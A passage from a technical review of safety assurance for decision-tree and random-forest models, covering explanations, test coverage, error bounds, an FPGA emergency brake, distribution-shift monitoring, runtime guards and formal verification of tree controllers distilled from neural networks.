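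Nahata and colleagues turn a tree's path into a sentence that explains why the risk is high. They also add a "what-if" explanation by looking for a nearby leaf with a different output. To explain a forest, they choose one of its trees, which for the risk score is the tree with the median prediction. The explanation is exact for that tree but may not reflect how the rest of the forest reached its output.

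In one example, the forest rated another vehicle as high risk. According to the what-if explanation, the rating would be low if that vehicle were travelling faster than 23.5 metres per second, or about 85 kilometres per hour. This may be useful to an engineer debugging the model, but it is no use as driving advice. The explanation of the high rating also refers to inputs such as "alpha5", the rate at which one edge of the other vehicle moves across the view from a point on the car. Most people would find even a short path through such inputs hard to read.

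Nahata and colleagues report trying the suggested change in two examples, and the predicted risk fell as expected in both, from 0.49 to 0.26 and from 0.39 to 0.28. They did not test whether the explanations helped engineers find more faults. Being within 10 metres of a car is also common in ordinary traffic, so predicting it well does not show that a vehicle using the model would avoid collisions.

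### Explaining a diagnosis

A system for diagnosing retinal disease combines learned models with rules from experts. Its developers used 699 eye scans from a hospital in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, to train a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network, and extracted rules from each. Software agents with different rules then argue for different diagnoses, and the argument also uses the experts' rules. The system uses an assurance case to explain the resulting diagnosis to the ophthalmologist.

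This gives an ophthalmologist or auditor specific reasons to challenge. The developers report that the system can extract rules, resolve disagreements and generate the documents. None of this shows that the diagnoses are safe to act on, because a well-organised argument can rest on a wrong rule, and models trained on scans from the same hospital may share a bias.

Later work from the same group, by Marginean and Groza (2026), in *From ML Predictions to Informed Diagnostic Assistance Using the Toulmin Model*, organises a retinal diagnosis according to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The model has six parts, which are easy to illustrate with the robot:

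- The claim is that the robot should stop.
- The grounds are that an obstacle is 1.5 metres away and the speed is 1.4 metres per second.
- The warrant is the rule that a fast approach within 2 metres calls for a stop.
- The backing is the braking tests that support this rule.
- The qualifier is how certain the conclusion is.
- The rebuttal is that the sensor may have reported an obstacle that is not there.

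A decision path shows the grounds for a decision and the rule applied, including the threshold the algorithm chose. It lacks the backing for that rule, because the tree does not record whether braking tests support the threshold.

### Whether people catch more errors

Even an exact explanation helps only if its reader can use it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) questions whether clinicians have the technical knowledge to interrogate and debug a model. A doctor may recognise that asthma should not lower a patient's risk but have no way to judge whether the threshold for a blood test should be 4.1 or 4.6. The survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) adds that a model can have other desirable properties, such as reliability, without being explainable, and that the benefits of explanation still had to be proven in practice.

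A direct test would give two groups of reviewers equally accurate models, one readable and one opaque, with the same faults planted in both. Researchers would count how many faults each group found and how many correct outputs it rejected. The second count matters because reviewers who object to everything would find every fault.

SAIC's study of nuclear-power systems found that reading rules by hand was unreliable, even though written rules are about as readable as a model can be. The study did not compare readable models with opaque ones, so it does not show whether readability helps, but it is a good reason not to rely on reading alone.

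### Explanation in a safety case

Explanation matters most when engineers cannot write down a complete requirement. For the robot, they can state when it must stop and prove that the tree complies. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* starts from the problem that many medical models lack such a clear specification. Nobody has a formula for exactly when each patient can come off a ventilator. An explanation showing that a model relies on medically plausible inputs can support part of the safety argument. Such evidence is not sufficient on its own, as the paper concludes, since a model can rely on the right inputs and still give the wrong advice.

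Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, show how to argue that a model is interpretable enough for a stated purpose. They divide the argument into method, context and format. For an investigator who has to find out why the robot hit someone, it might run as follows:

- **Method:** The robot logs its inputs and the tree's decision path, which is an exact record of the calculation.
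- **Context:** The investigator can get the log after an accident, at the place where the investigation happens.
- **Format:** The log gives distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, and marks the input on a drawing of the four leaf regions.

The same log would be useless to a person walking towards the robot, who needs to know in advance whether it will stop. A warning light would help more. Ward and Habli therefore want developers to state who needs the explanation and when, instead of claiming that a model is interpretable in general.

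The argument about method also has to show that the explanation is faithful enough to the model. Ward and Habli warn that even a high-fidelity copy of the model can mislead. It may not reflect causes, several different copies may fit equally well, and small changes in the input may produce a very different explanation. For a single tree, a team can avoid most of these problems by using the decision path itself as the explanation, provided the team also checks for redundant tests.

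Ward and Habli apply their pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and the second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so Ward and Habli consider the system's overall logic transparent, although neither network is readable. They say this increases clinicians' understanding and trust, but give no measurements of either. A clinician can compare the map with the scan and catch a mistake by the first network. But if the second network misinterprets a correct map, the clinician can't tell why from the map alone.

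## Testing before release and monitoring in use

A model that engineers have read and verified can still fail when it runs on a real machine. The installed program may round its thresholds or respond too late, and a robot may end up in a corridor unlike the one where the engineers collected their data. Teams test before release and monitor in use to find such problems.

### Tests that reach every leaf

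Testers of ordinary software measure how much of a program their tests exercise. *Advancing Test Data Selection by Leveraging Decision Tree Structures* (Silveira, Durelli and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to decision trees with two criteria. Leaf coverage requires at least one test that ends in each leaf. Boundary coverage requires tests at or just beside the thresholds on the path to each leaf.

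The robot's original tree can satisfy both criteria without revealing its fault. These six tests include an input on each side of every threshold:

| Test | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | stop |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 | continue |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | continue |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.01 | stop |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | stop |
| 6 | 2.01 | 1.50 | continue |

Tests 1, 2, 4 and 6 are enough to reach all four leaves. But none of the six tests is in the box that the safety requirement covers, because the tester chose them from the tree's thresholds, which are unrelated to the requirement.

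Adding the requirement's limits solves this. The distances 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 and the speeds 0.8 and 1.0 divide the rectangle into twelve cells. Within a cell the tree always gives the same output, and the requirement applies either everywhere or nowhere, so testing one point in each cell is equivalent to a proof. This method doesn't scale, because an ensemble with 20 inputs and 50 thresholds on each would have 51^20 cells, or about 10^34.

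Coverage figures also depend on how a programmer writes the tree. *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) defines decision coverage as running every statement and making every decision come out both true and false. For a tree written as nested if-statements, this is the same as reaching every leaf. But many programs store the thresholds in a table and use a single comparison inside a loop. The input *d* = 3.0, *v* = 0.5 fails the robot's first test and passes its second, so that comparison comes out both true and false, and the tester could report full coverage after reaching only one of the four leaves. *UCov* (2014) shows that even in conventional code, tests with full statement and branch coverage can leave some of an algorithm's scenarios untested.

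Silveira and colleagues tried their criteria on 16 public datasets. They trained a decision tree on each dataset, used the tree to choose tests, and ran those tests on a *k*-nearest neighbours model, which labels a case by its most similar training records. The median accuracy was 0.91 in ordinary cross-validation, 0.63 on the leaf-coverage tests and 0.52 on the boundary tests. They interpret the lower scores as a sign that the tests are more effective.

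Some of that drop comes from the choice of tests. One test per leaf gives a leaf with a single odd record as much weight as a leaf with hundreds, and the largest tree had 1,081 leaves for about 10,000 records. Moving a record across a threshold can also change its correct label, so some apparent errors on the boundary tests may have been right answers. The scores are a reason to test near thresholds, but they are not estimates of accuracy in use.

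The same researchers also used mutation testing, which checks how well the tests detect faults. A program plants a small fault in the tree, for instance by reversing a comparison or swapping two thresholds. The tests catch the fault if the altered tree gives a different output from the original on at least one of them. Tests drawn from the datasets caught about 80 per cent of 12,333 such faults. Of the 2,425 they missed, roughly 2,270 had < in place of ≤.

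Silveira and colleagues treat those trees as equivalent to the originals because the learning program puts each threshold between recorded values, so no record falls exactly on one. The difference can still affect safety, as it would for the robot with a speed threshold of exactly 0.8, so a tester has to write a test for that exact value by hand.

### What an error-free test run proves

Suppose that a model makes no errors in *n* independent tests drawn from the conditions of use. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

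$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no errors in 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3 per cent. For a larger number of tests, *n*, it is close to 3/*n*. One error in 1,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.47 per cent.

These figures fall far short of the strictest safety targets. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 requires fewer than 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour. A robot that decides twice a second makes 7,200 decisions an hour, so an error rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about 22 wrong decisions an hour. To support the SIL 4 target by testing alone, the team would need about 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, which is 34,000 years for one robot or 34 years for a fleet of a thousand.

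The tests also have to be independent, and two readings taken half a second apart on the same approach are nearly the same test. Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues (2010), in *A Bayesian Methodology for Estimating Uncertainty of Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems*, trained trees to predict when two aircraft are dangerously close during take-off or landing. They had 2,500 radar readings, but around 40 came from each pair of aircraft, so the data covered only about 60 encounters. Even if the trees made no errors on 60 independent encounters, the upper bound on their error rate would be 4.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

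### A brake made of two random forests

A group at the University of São Paulo had the same problem with an emergency brake it had built for an autonomous vehicle. The group used the brake to try out Safety ArtISt, a seven-step method it had developed for assuring systems that contain AI. The brake ran on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

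The design has two random forests of three trees each, with one forest per chip. The six trees have depths from 3 to 9. A third, simpler chip averages the two forests' probabilities and applies the brakes if the result is at least 0.5. The group also considered nearest neighbours, support vector machines and neural networks, but decision trees performed better in early trials.

The inputs are the distance to the obstacle, the speed and the available braking power. The group generated datasets of 57,286 records from the equations of motion and added sensor noise. In tests, the system braked in 99.4 per cent of the cases where braking was needed and did not brake in 99.1 per cent of the others.

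That fell far short of the target for missed braking, which was the SIL 4 limit. The system made 7,200 decisions an hour. If a tenth of them call for braking, as in the records, and the system misses 0.6 per cent of those, it fails to brake about four times an hour. The group calculated that the brake would meet its targets only if the vehicle could tolerate at least six errors of each kind per hour. The group judged the brake unsafe and did not go on to the detailed analysis of hardware failures.

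Many of the misses were close to the point where braking becomes necessary. When sensor noise made a necessary stop look unnecessary, the forests missed 24.3 per cent of cases. A braking formula applied to the same noisy readings with no safety margin would, by definition, miss all of these cases. But engineers can easily add a margin to a formula, and the group notes that commercial train-control systems based on such equations meet their safety targets.

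A missed decision may not lead to a collision, since the system decides again half a second later. But the next reading will be similar, so the system may well make the same mistake. An analysis that treats the misses as independent could therefore underestimate the risk.

### Rounding, timing and memory faults

The São Paulo group put the forests on chips using Conifer, a program that translates trained trees into a circuit description. The circuit stores each value in a fixed number of binary digits. With six digits after the binary point, 44 of roughly 57,000 outputs differed from those of the original software. With nine digits, six outputs differed, and with twelve, none did.

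Such differences can invalidate a proof. Suppose the robot's speed threshold is 0.799, which meets the requirement to stop at speeds of 0.8 or more. With six binary digits, the chip can represent only multiples of 1/64, so it stores both 0.799 and 0.8 as 51/64. At a speed of 0.8, the test "speed ≤ threshold" is then true, so the robot continues. With twelve digits, the two numbers stay distinct and the robot stops. The team should therefore repeat the proof with the rounded numbers.

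Timing is one of the easier things to assure for a tree, because a tree of depth *D* never needs more than *D* comparisons. On the slower of the two São Paulo chips, a forest of depth 9 took 14 clock cycles, or about 0.6 microseconds. On an ordinary processor, a worst-case estimate must also allow for the slowest possible memory access at each comparison, so a measured average such as CatBoost's 1.2 milliseconds is not a safe limit. A rule engine's running time is harder to bound because the number of rules that fire depends on the facts.

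The interval between decisions can matter much more than the calculation time. Suppose the repaired robot tree, which stops fast approaches at 2.85 metres, runs every half second. At 3 metres per second and a distance of 2.86 metres, it outputs "continue". By the next decision the robot has travelled 1.5 metres and is only 1.36 metres away, but it needs 2.85 metres to stop. The threshold would have to be 4.35 metres, but a proof about single outputs would not show that 2.85 is too low.

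Radiation can also change a tree after release by occasionally flipping a bit in memory. A flip in the last bit of the 32-bit number that stores the 2.85-metre threshold moves it by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. But if the highest bit of the exponent flips, the threshold becomes practically zero, and at any speed above 0.7 the robot continues until it is half a metre from the obstacle.

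Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit, and regular checksums can reveal that the stored tree has changed. Safety-critical computers, such as those in anti-lock brakes, often use two processors that run the same code in step and raise an error when their results differ. This catches a fault in one processor, but it does not help if both read the same corrupted threshold, because both then produce the same wrong result.

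Having two separate chips avoids that problem, but the São Paulo design has other weaknesses. It sensibly applies the brakes if a chip stops sending updates, but a faulty chip might keep sending plausible values. If one forest gives a probability of 0.9 and a fault makes the other output 0, the average is 0.45 and the vehicle does not brake. Braking whenever either forest calls for it would prevent this, but it would cause more unnecessary stops. The two circuits also share five of their seven code modules, all from the same translation program, so an error in a shared module could affect both forests.

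### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. The outermost leaf regions of a decision tree have no outer limit unless somebody adds one, so the tree gives the same output far beyond its training data as it does just beyond it. The probability in a leaf comes from the training records that reached it, and it does not fall as an input gets farther from those records.

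The aircraft tree that Schetinin and colleagues printed, for example, puts the probability of an alert at 0.89 or higher whenever two aircraft are more than 1,847 units apart, even if they are a million units apart. Presumably most of the widely separated pairs in the training data happened to be labelled as alerts. That error would at least be on the cautious side. Another leaf puts the probability of an alert at 0.00, with no limit on how fast one of the aircraft may be moving in a certain direction.

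Teams can look for harmful dataset shifts before release. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a stress test that needs no new data and applies it to two random forests that predict sepsis. The test set had 10,000 patients, 2.1 per cent of whom had sepsis. The reviewer decides which variables may change and which must keep the same distribution as in the full dataset. The method then searches for the group of patients, of a chosen size, on which the model does worst.

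An invented example shows why this choice matters. Four equally large groups of patients have these error rates:

| | Doctor ordered a blood test | No blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 2% | 4% |
| Older patients | 5% | 15% |

The average error is 6.5 per cent. If every characteristic of the patients may vary, the worst half consists of all the older patients, with an error of 10 per cent. This represents the model's performance in a hospital with an older population. If the age distribution must stay fixed, the worst half consists of the patients without a blood test, with an error of 9.5 per cent. This represents its performance in a hospital with the same patients, where doctors do not order the test.

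Formally, the method computes

$$R = \sup_h \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z) \mid Z\big] = 1-\alpha.$$

Here *Z* stands for the variables whose distribution stays fixed and *W* for those that may change. The size of the group is 1 − α, *μ* is the model's expected loss for given values of *W* and *Z*, and *h* is a number from 0 to 1 that selects patients for the group. The constraint makes *h* select the same share of patients at every value of *Z*. In practice *μ* is unknown, so a second learned model estimates it, and the method corrects for the bias this would otherwise introduce.

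When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the patients' features vary and looked for the worst 60 per cent, the group's ages differed substantially from those in the full dataset, but the ages did not change when they varied only how doctors ordered tests.

The method can only reweight patients who are already in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that one cannot reliably estimate a model's performance in intensive care from emergency department records, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. Rare conditions are also difficult because there are few cases to test on. The sepsis test set had about 210 patients with the condition, so a worst-case group of a tenth of the patients might contain only about 20 of them. A model that never predicted sepsis would be right for 97.9 per cent of patients, so the reviewer needs a loss measure that penalises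 missed cases heavily.

It is also hard to predict which shift will make a model perform worse. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) used intensive-care records of more than 60,000 patients from two hospitals to study sepsis prediction. Tuned baseline models performed no worse at a hospital they had not been trained on, so the benchmark splits patients by how long they have been in intensive care, with up to 47 hours for training and longer stays for testing. A team that checked its model only at a second hospital could miss a problem with long-stay patients.

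### Signals that a model may be wrong

In use, the correct answer is often unknown when the model gives its output, so monitors rely on indirect signs. In a random forest, disagreement among the trees is one readily available sign. If 95 of 100 trees output "stop", the forest's output is probably more reliable than if 55 do.

Schetinin and colleagues measured confidence by this kind of agreement, using trees sampled by a Bayesian method instead of an ordinary forest. The combined trees misclassified 14.3 per cent of the test readings. Their outputs were confident and correct for 62.77 per cent, which leaves about 23 per cent that were correct but uncertain. A controller who checked every uncertain output by hand would therefore spend much of the time confirming correct outputs. The trees can also agree on a wrong output, which Schetinin and colleagues attribute to noise or overlapping classes.

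Disagreement between trees is a poor measure of uncertainty far from the training data. If no tree in the robot's forest has a distance threshold above 5 metres, a reading of 90 metres follows the same path through every tree as a reading of 5.1, provided the other inputs are unchanged. The trees may agree completely because none of them has any training data at that distance. A simple range check would catch the 90-metre reading, but not an unfamiliar combination of values that are each within range.

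The uncertainty wrapper, a method from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, instead estimates reliability from the conditions in which the model is working. It adds a small decision tree that sorts test cases by factors such as lighting or dirt on the sensor. Each leaf gets an upper bound on the model's error rate, calculated from the test cases in that leaf. For the robot, with invented numbers, the wrapper might look like this:

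| Conditions | Test cases | Errors | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sensor | 2,000 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Dusty sensor, normal light | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Dusty sensor, direct sunlight | 40 | 2 | 14.9% |

The robot could slow down in the second set of conditions and remain stationary in the third. The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so it works equally well for a forest or a neural network. But each bound applies to the average risk in a leaf, and an individual input may be much riskier. The bounds also don't account for conditions that nobody thought to measure, such as a new type of glass door. If 20 leaves each have a bound at 95 per cent confidence, at least one bound may well be too low.

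Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, similarly adjust confidence to conditions such as fog and lighting. They monitor a neural network that detects obstacles for a self-parking car. A Bayesian network combines live measurements of the surroundings with evidence about the data and the model, and a decision tree learns the limits of safe operation from simulations.

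The published limits show that such a tree needs checking too. In certain light and fog, one rule puts the car outside its limits at any speed above 43.79 kilometres per hour. Another puts it back inside above 56.64 kilometres per hour if no more than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls per hour (heavy rain on the paper's scale). At 60 kilometres per hour both rules can apply. The leaves of a tree cannot overlap, so the published list is probably missing a condition. Even with that condition restored, the rules would allow the car to drive at 60 but not at 50. A monotone constraint on speed would have prevented this.

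SafeML, a monitoring method introduced in 2020, compares batches of recent inputs with the training data. It measures the difference with statistics such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If half of the robot's approaches in the training data had speeds of at most 1.0 metre per second, but only a fifth of the last 200 did, the distance would be at least 0.3. If the distance exceeds a chosen limit, the system can request more data, warn a person or hand over control.

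Because SafeML needs a batch of readings, it cannot flag a single strange one in time to prevent a collision. If engineers apply it to each input variable separately, they can also miss a change in how the variables combine. For instance, fast approaches might shift from mostly long range to mostly short range while the overall distributions of distance and speed stay the same. A slippery new floor could make the model unsafe without changing its inputs, and a busier corridor might set off an alarm even though the tree still handles it correctly.

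Monitoring the outputs as well helps detect failures that produce no unusual inputs. If the robot normally stops 30 times a day and suddenly does not stop at all, somebody should investigate. Similarly, somebody should have noticed when the hospital alert stopped appearing after a drug code changed.

### Guards and fallbacks

None of these signals shows that a particular output is safe. A guard is a conventional rule that overrides the model, and it can show that an output meets some of the safety requirements. For the robot, the guard could stop the wheels whenever the distance is no greater than the braking distance plus a margin for sensor error and the time between decisions.

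*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* describes unfinished work on a safety controller for railways. A neural network predicts which track is free, and the separate controller checks the prediction before the train can use it. The developers build the controller with the B method, in which they prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. This arrangement would also suit a random forest.

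A guard can still fail in the same way as the model if both use the same sensor, because one wrong distance reading can cause both to fail. A second sensor that works on a different principle would help. A bumper switch would also help, but only after contact.

The guard also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for the robot, except when its load can topple or another robot is close behind, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. When stopping is unsafe or impossible, a simpler controller has to take over. Engineers have tried this on a small rover and a balancing pendulum, with the monitor and backup controller running in a protected part of the same computer. The monitor has to hand over control while the backup can still recover. For example, if a robot needs 2.85 metres to stop, even a perfect backup cannot stop it within one metre.

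A team should record every time the guard intervenes. If it starts to intervene ten times a day instead of once a week, the model or its surroundings have probably changed, and the team can investigate before a situation arises that the guard does not cover.

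## Decision trees as controllers and as copies of neural networks

A controller's output affects its next input, so the model causes some of the situations that trigger a guard. When the robot's tree outputs "continue", the robot moves closer to the obstacle, and the next decision is based on that new position. A safety claim about a controller therefore has to cover whole sequences of decisions.

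### Why single decisions are not enough

The repaired tree makes the robot stop at distances up to 0.5 metres, or up to 2.85 metres if its speed is above 0.7. The tree passes a proof that checks each decision separately, but if it runs only every half second, the robot can stop too late, either at top speed or in a slow approach.

Suppose that the robot approaches at a steady 0.7 metres per second. It covers 0.35 metres between decisions and needs 0.26 metres to stop. If it starts somewhere between 1.0 and 1.3 metres from the obstacle, this happens:

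| Time | Possible distances | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 to 1.30 m | continue |
| 0.5 s | 0.65 to 0.95 m | continue |
| 1.0 s | 0.30 to 0.50 m | stop, in time |
| 1.0 s | above 0.50, up to 0.60 m | continue |
| 1.5 s | above 0.15, up to 0.25 m | stop, too late |

The robot hits the obstacle from every starting distance above 1.2 metres, which is a third of the range. Raising the lower distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.62 metres prevents this.

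The table follows a reachable set, meaning all the states the system could be in at a given moment. At one second, the tree's threshold splits the set in two, and only one part is safe.

### Training a tree to imitate a network

For harder control tasks, nobody may know the right action in every situation, so engineers cannot label the records. They often use reinforcement learning instead, which usually produces a neural network. They can then train a tree to imitate the network, a process called distillation.

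The obvious way to copy a neural network into a decision tree is to record the network's decisions and train the tree on them. But a small mistake by the tree can lead to a state that the network would have avoided, so the training data doesn't cover it. The DAGGER algorithm addresses this by letting the tree take control and adding to the training data what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.

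Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAGGER with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Run the network and record its action in each state.
2. Train a tree on the records, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Let the tree take control, and record the network's choice in each state it reaches.
4. Add these records to the old ones, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

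The weight of a state *s* is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward the network would collect from that state onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it took action *a* first. Suppose that an unnecessary stop costs the robot 1 point and a collision costs 100. A record from a slow approach at 4 metres then has a weight of about 1, and one from a fast approach at 1 metre has a weight of about 100.

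Bastani and colleagues use an example to show that counting a policy's disagreements with the network is not enough, because the count can rank a useless policy above a much better one. In their example, the first policy differs from the network at a single step, but at that step it misses the turn to the goal and earns no reward. The second differs at almost every step but reaches another goal worth nearly as much.

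The VIPER paper also proves that weighting mistakes by their cost gives a better performance guarantee than DAGGER's. But the proof needs a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so the guarantee does not extend to VIPER.

On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still do not give the best possible performance for their size. Some tasks also need a very large tree. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 96 per cent of the network's reward.

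Engineers can also learn a tree directly by reinforcement learning, or derive one from a table of actions that a formal method has produced. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) notes that existing methods may need an accurate policy or a formal model to start from, and may not guarantee the quality or size of the tree.

### Proving that the loop is safe

Bastani and colleagues tested the verification on a simplified Pong in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 trial games. An SMT solver then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed this, and the solver proved that the new tree never loses.

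The solver only had to examine 40 steps to prove this. The ball moves at least one unit vertically per step on a screen 20 units high, so a ball that starts in the upper half must return there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. If it always returns, the same argument applies from that point, and so on indefinitely.

Their proof for cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves sideways to keep a pole upright, is much weaker. It covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

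Both proofs look at the system only at separate moments. A drone could be inside its safe corridor at every decision but leave it briefly in between. In 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, presented a method that also covers the time between decisions. In each control cycle, it does the following:

1. Split the current set of states at the tree's thresholds, so that every state in a piece gets the same action.
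2. For each piece, compute a region that contains every state the system can pass through before the next decision.
3. Check these regions against the requirement, and start the next cycle from the states possible at its end.

The computed regions are usually somewhat larger than the true ones, so the method can raise a false alarm but cannot miss a violation in the mathematical model of the system.

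Splitting takes the most computation, because a tree with four leaves could in principle produce 4^30 pieces (about 10^18) after 30 decisions. In practice, thresholds often miss the set entirely, and then it doesn't need to be split. The problem is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of decisions, so a program probably needs exponential time in the worst case. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case.

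The cart-pole tree in the experiments has only two tests. According to the slides by Schilling and colleagues, it pushes the cart one way if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and the other way otherwise. They proved that this tree keeps the pole's angle within 0.06 forever by computing reachable states until the program found no new ones. The paper gives this limit in degrees, but its equations use radians, so the limit is probably about 3.4 degrees.

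They also verified a tree with 177 nodes that steers a simulated quadrotor along a corridor for 30 decisions. The verification took 84 seconds according to the paper's table and 6.5 minutes according to its text. Researchers who had verified the original network had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes.

Trees can be harder to verify than neural networks in one respect, because a tree's action can change abruptly at a threshold. A typical neural controller gives similar actions in similar states, which helps to keep the reachable set from splitting. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a tree controller for a cart-pole whose pole starts hanging down.

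### Predicate abstraction for tree ensembles

Predicate abstraction tracks groups of states rather than exact sets. A program chooses statements that are either true or false in each state, and groups the states in which the same statements are true. An arrow runs from one group to another if the controller can take the system from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from a group containing a starting state to a group containing an unsafe one, the controller is safe.

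Suppose the robot approaches at 0.7 metres per second with its threshold at 0.62 metres. The program first uses the statement "the distance is above 0.62" to separate a far group from a near group. An arrow leads from far to near, and another from near to a collision, because a robot 0.1 metres away at that speed cannot stop. This path is a false alarm, because the robot is always more than 0.27 metres away when the tree first outputs "stop". Adding the statement "the distance is above 0.27" splits the near group. The far group then leads only to the part where the robot can stop in time, so no path to a collision remains.

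*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to controllers made of many trees. It uses Veritas, the search tool for tree ensembles, to decide whether each arrow exists. The solver has to consider only one decision at a time instead of a whole sequence, as *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* explains.

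Veritas accepts only conditions that describe a box, so it cannot directly handle a rule such as "the two vehicles are 3 metres apart". Jain and colleagues add trees that impose a large penalty on cases that break such a rule, so the search avoids them.

Their tasks included moving aircraft parts for Airbus and keeping a small robot from driving into a wall. The ensembles, trained to imitate neural networks, performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller later verified more of the standard test problems in less time by storing large sets of states as compact diagrams. Their method requires whole-number variables, while Jain and colleagues' method also handles continuous ones.

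### Retraining a tree on its counterexamples

When a proof fails and leaves the team with an unsafe controller, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses the failure to improve the tree. It computes reachable sets until one contains a violation, then works backwards through the recorded actions to find earlier states from which the controller might still recover. It retrains the tree, starting half of the practice episodes from those states, and verifies the new tree.

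They compared VESPA with the same retraining procedure using only ordinary starting states. In the mountain-car task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, none of the 12 original trees was safe from every start. VESPA produced a tree proven safe in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for ordinary retraining, so the counterexamples helped, but retraining often worked without them.

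Cart-pole was harder. VESPA raised the average number of steps proven safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, and ordinary retraining raised it to at least 85.2, but no tree was proven safe for all 200 steps. At the usual 0.02 seconds per step, 92.7 steps is less than two seconds. Most VESPA runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The trees also got worse at the task, with their average score falling from 496 to 423 out of 500.

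König and colleagues say that their cart-pole proofs reach about nine times as far as earlier ones. They compare them with ten-step proofs and leave out the proof by Schilling and colleagues, which has no limit on the number of steps. However, that proof was for a much smaller tree, and the conditions may differ.

The experiments also show that a good score is weak evidence of safety. One tree trained with VIPER had a nearly perfect score but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 random episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

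A "safe" result from VESPA proves that one fixed tree is safe for the stated starting states and number of steps, in a known system without random effects. An "unsafe" result may be a false alarm. The tree learns before release, and one that kept learning in use would need a new proof after every change.

### Trees that imitate communicating drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses decision trees to study neural networks that control teams of drones. The simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange coded messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. *MAVIPER* (2022) had already extended VIPER to several agents, and Farooq and Iqbal added the messages and a complete verification process.

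The researchers trained one tree per drone on 100,000 recorded decisions, using inputs that they had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of test cases, compared with only 78.2 per cent when the trees used the raw observations. A program then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, which calculates the probability of events.

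The trees satisfied 16 of 18 properties. These are the five safety properties and the two failures, for five drones:

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% |
| Leaving the area | at most 5% | 2.1% |
| Always keeping the minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% |
| Always staying in contact | at least 90% | 94.3% |
| Capturing all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% |
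| Taking on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% |

The trees also met all the safety requirements with three and seven drones. But a collision rate of 0.3 per cent is still about one collision in every 330 episodes.

These results are estimates rather than proofs, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their bounds are conservative. A model of the whole team would be too large, so they check each pair of drones and add up the collision probabilities. They represent the other drones by random behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. For seven drones, the sum is 0.41 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error at another 1.68 percentage points and say the total would stay well below the 1 per cent limit, but the two figures add up to 2.09 per cent.

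In the PRISM model, each drone also occasionally takes a random action instead of the one its tree chose, so the model does not exactly represent either the trees or the networks. Without this randomness, the collision rate falls slightly, to 0.25 per cent.

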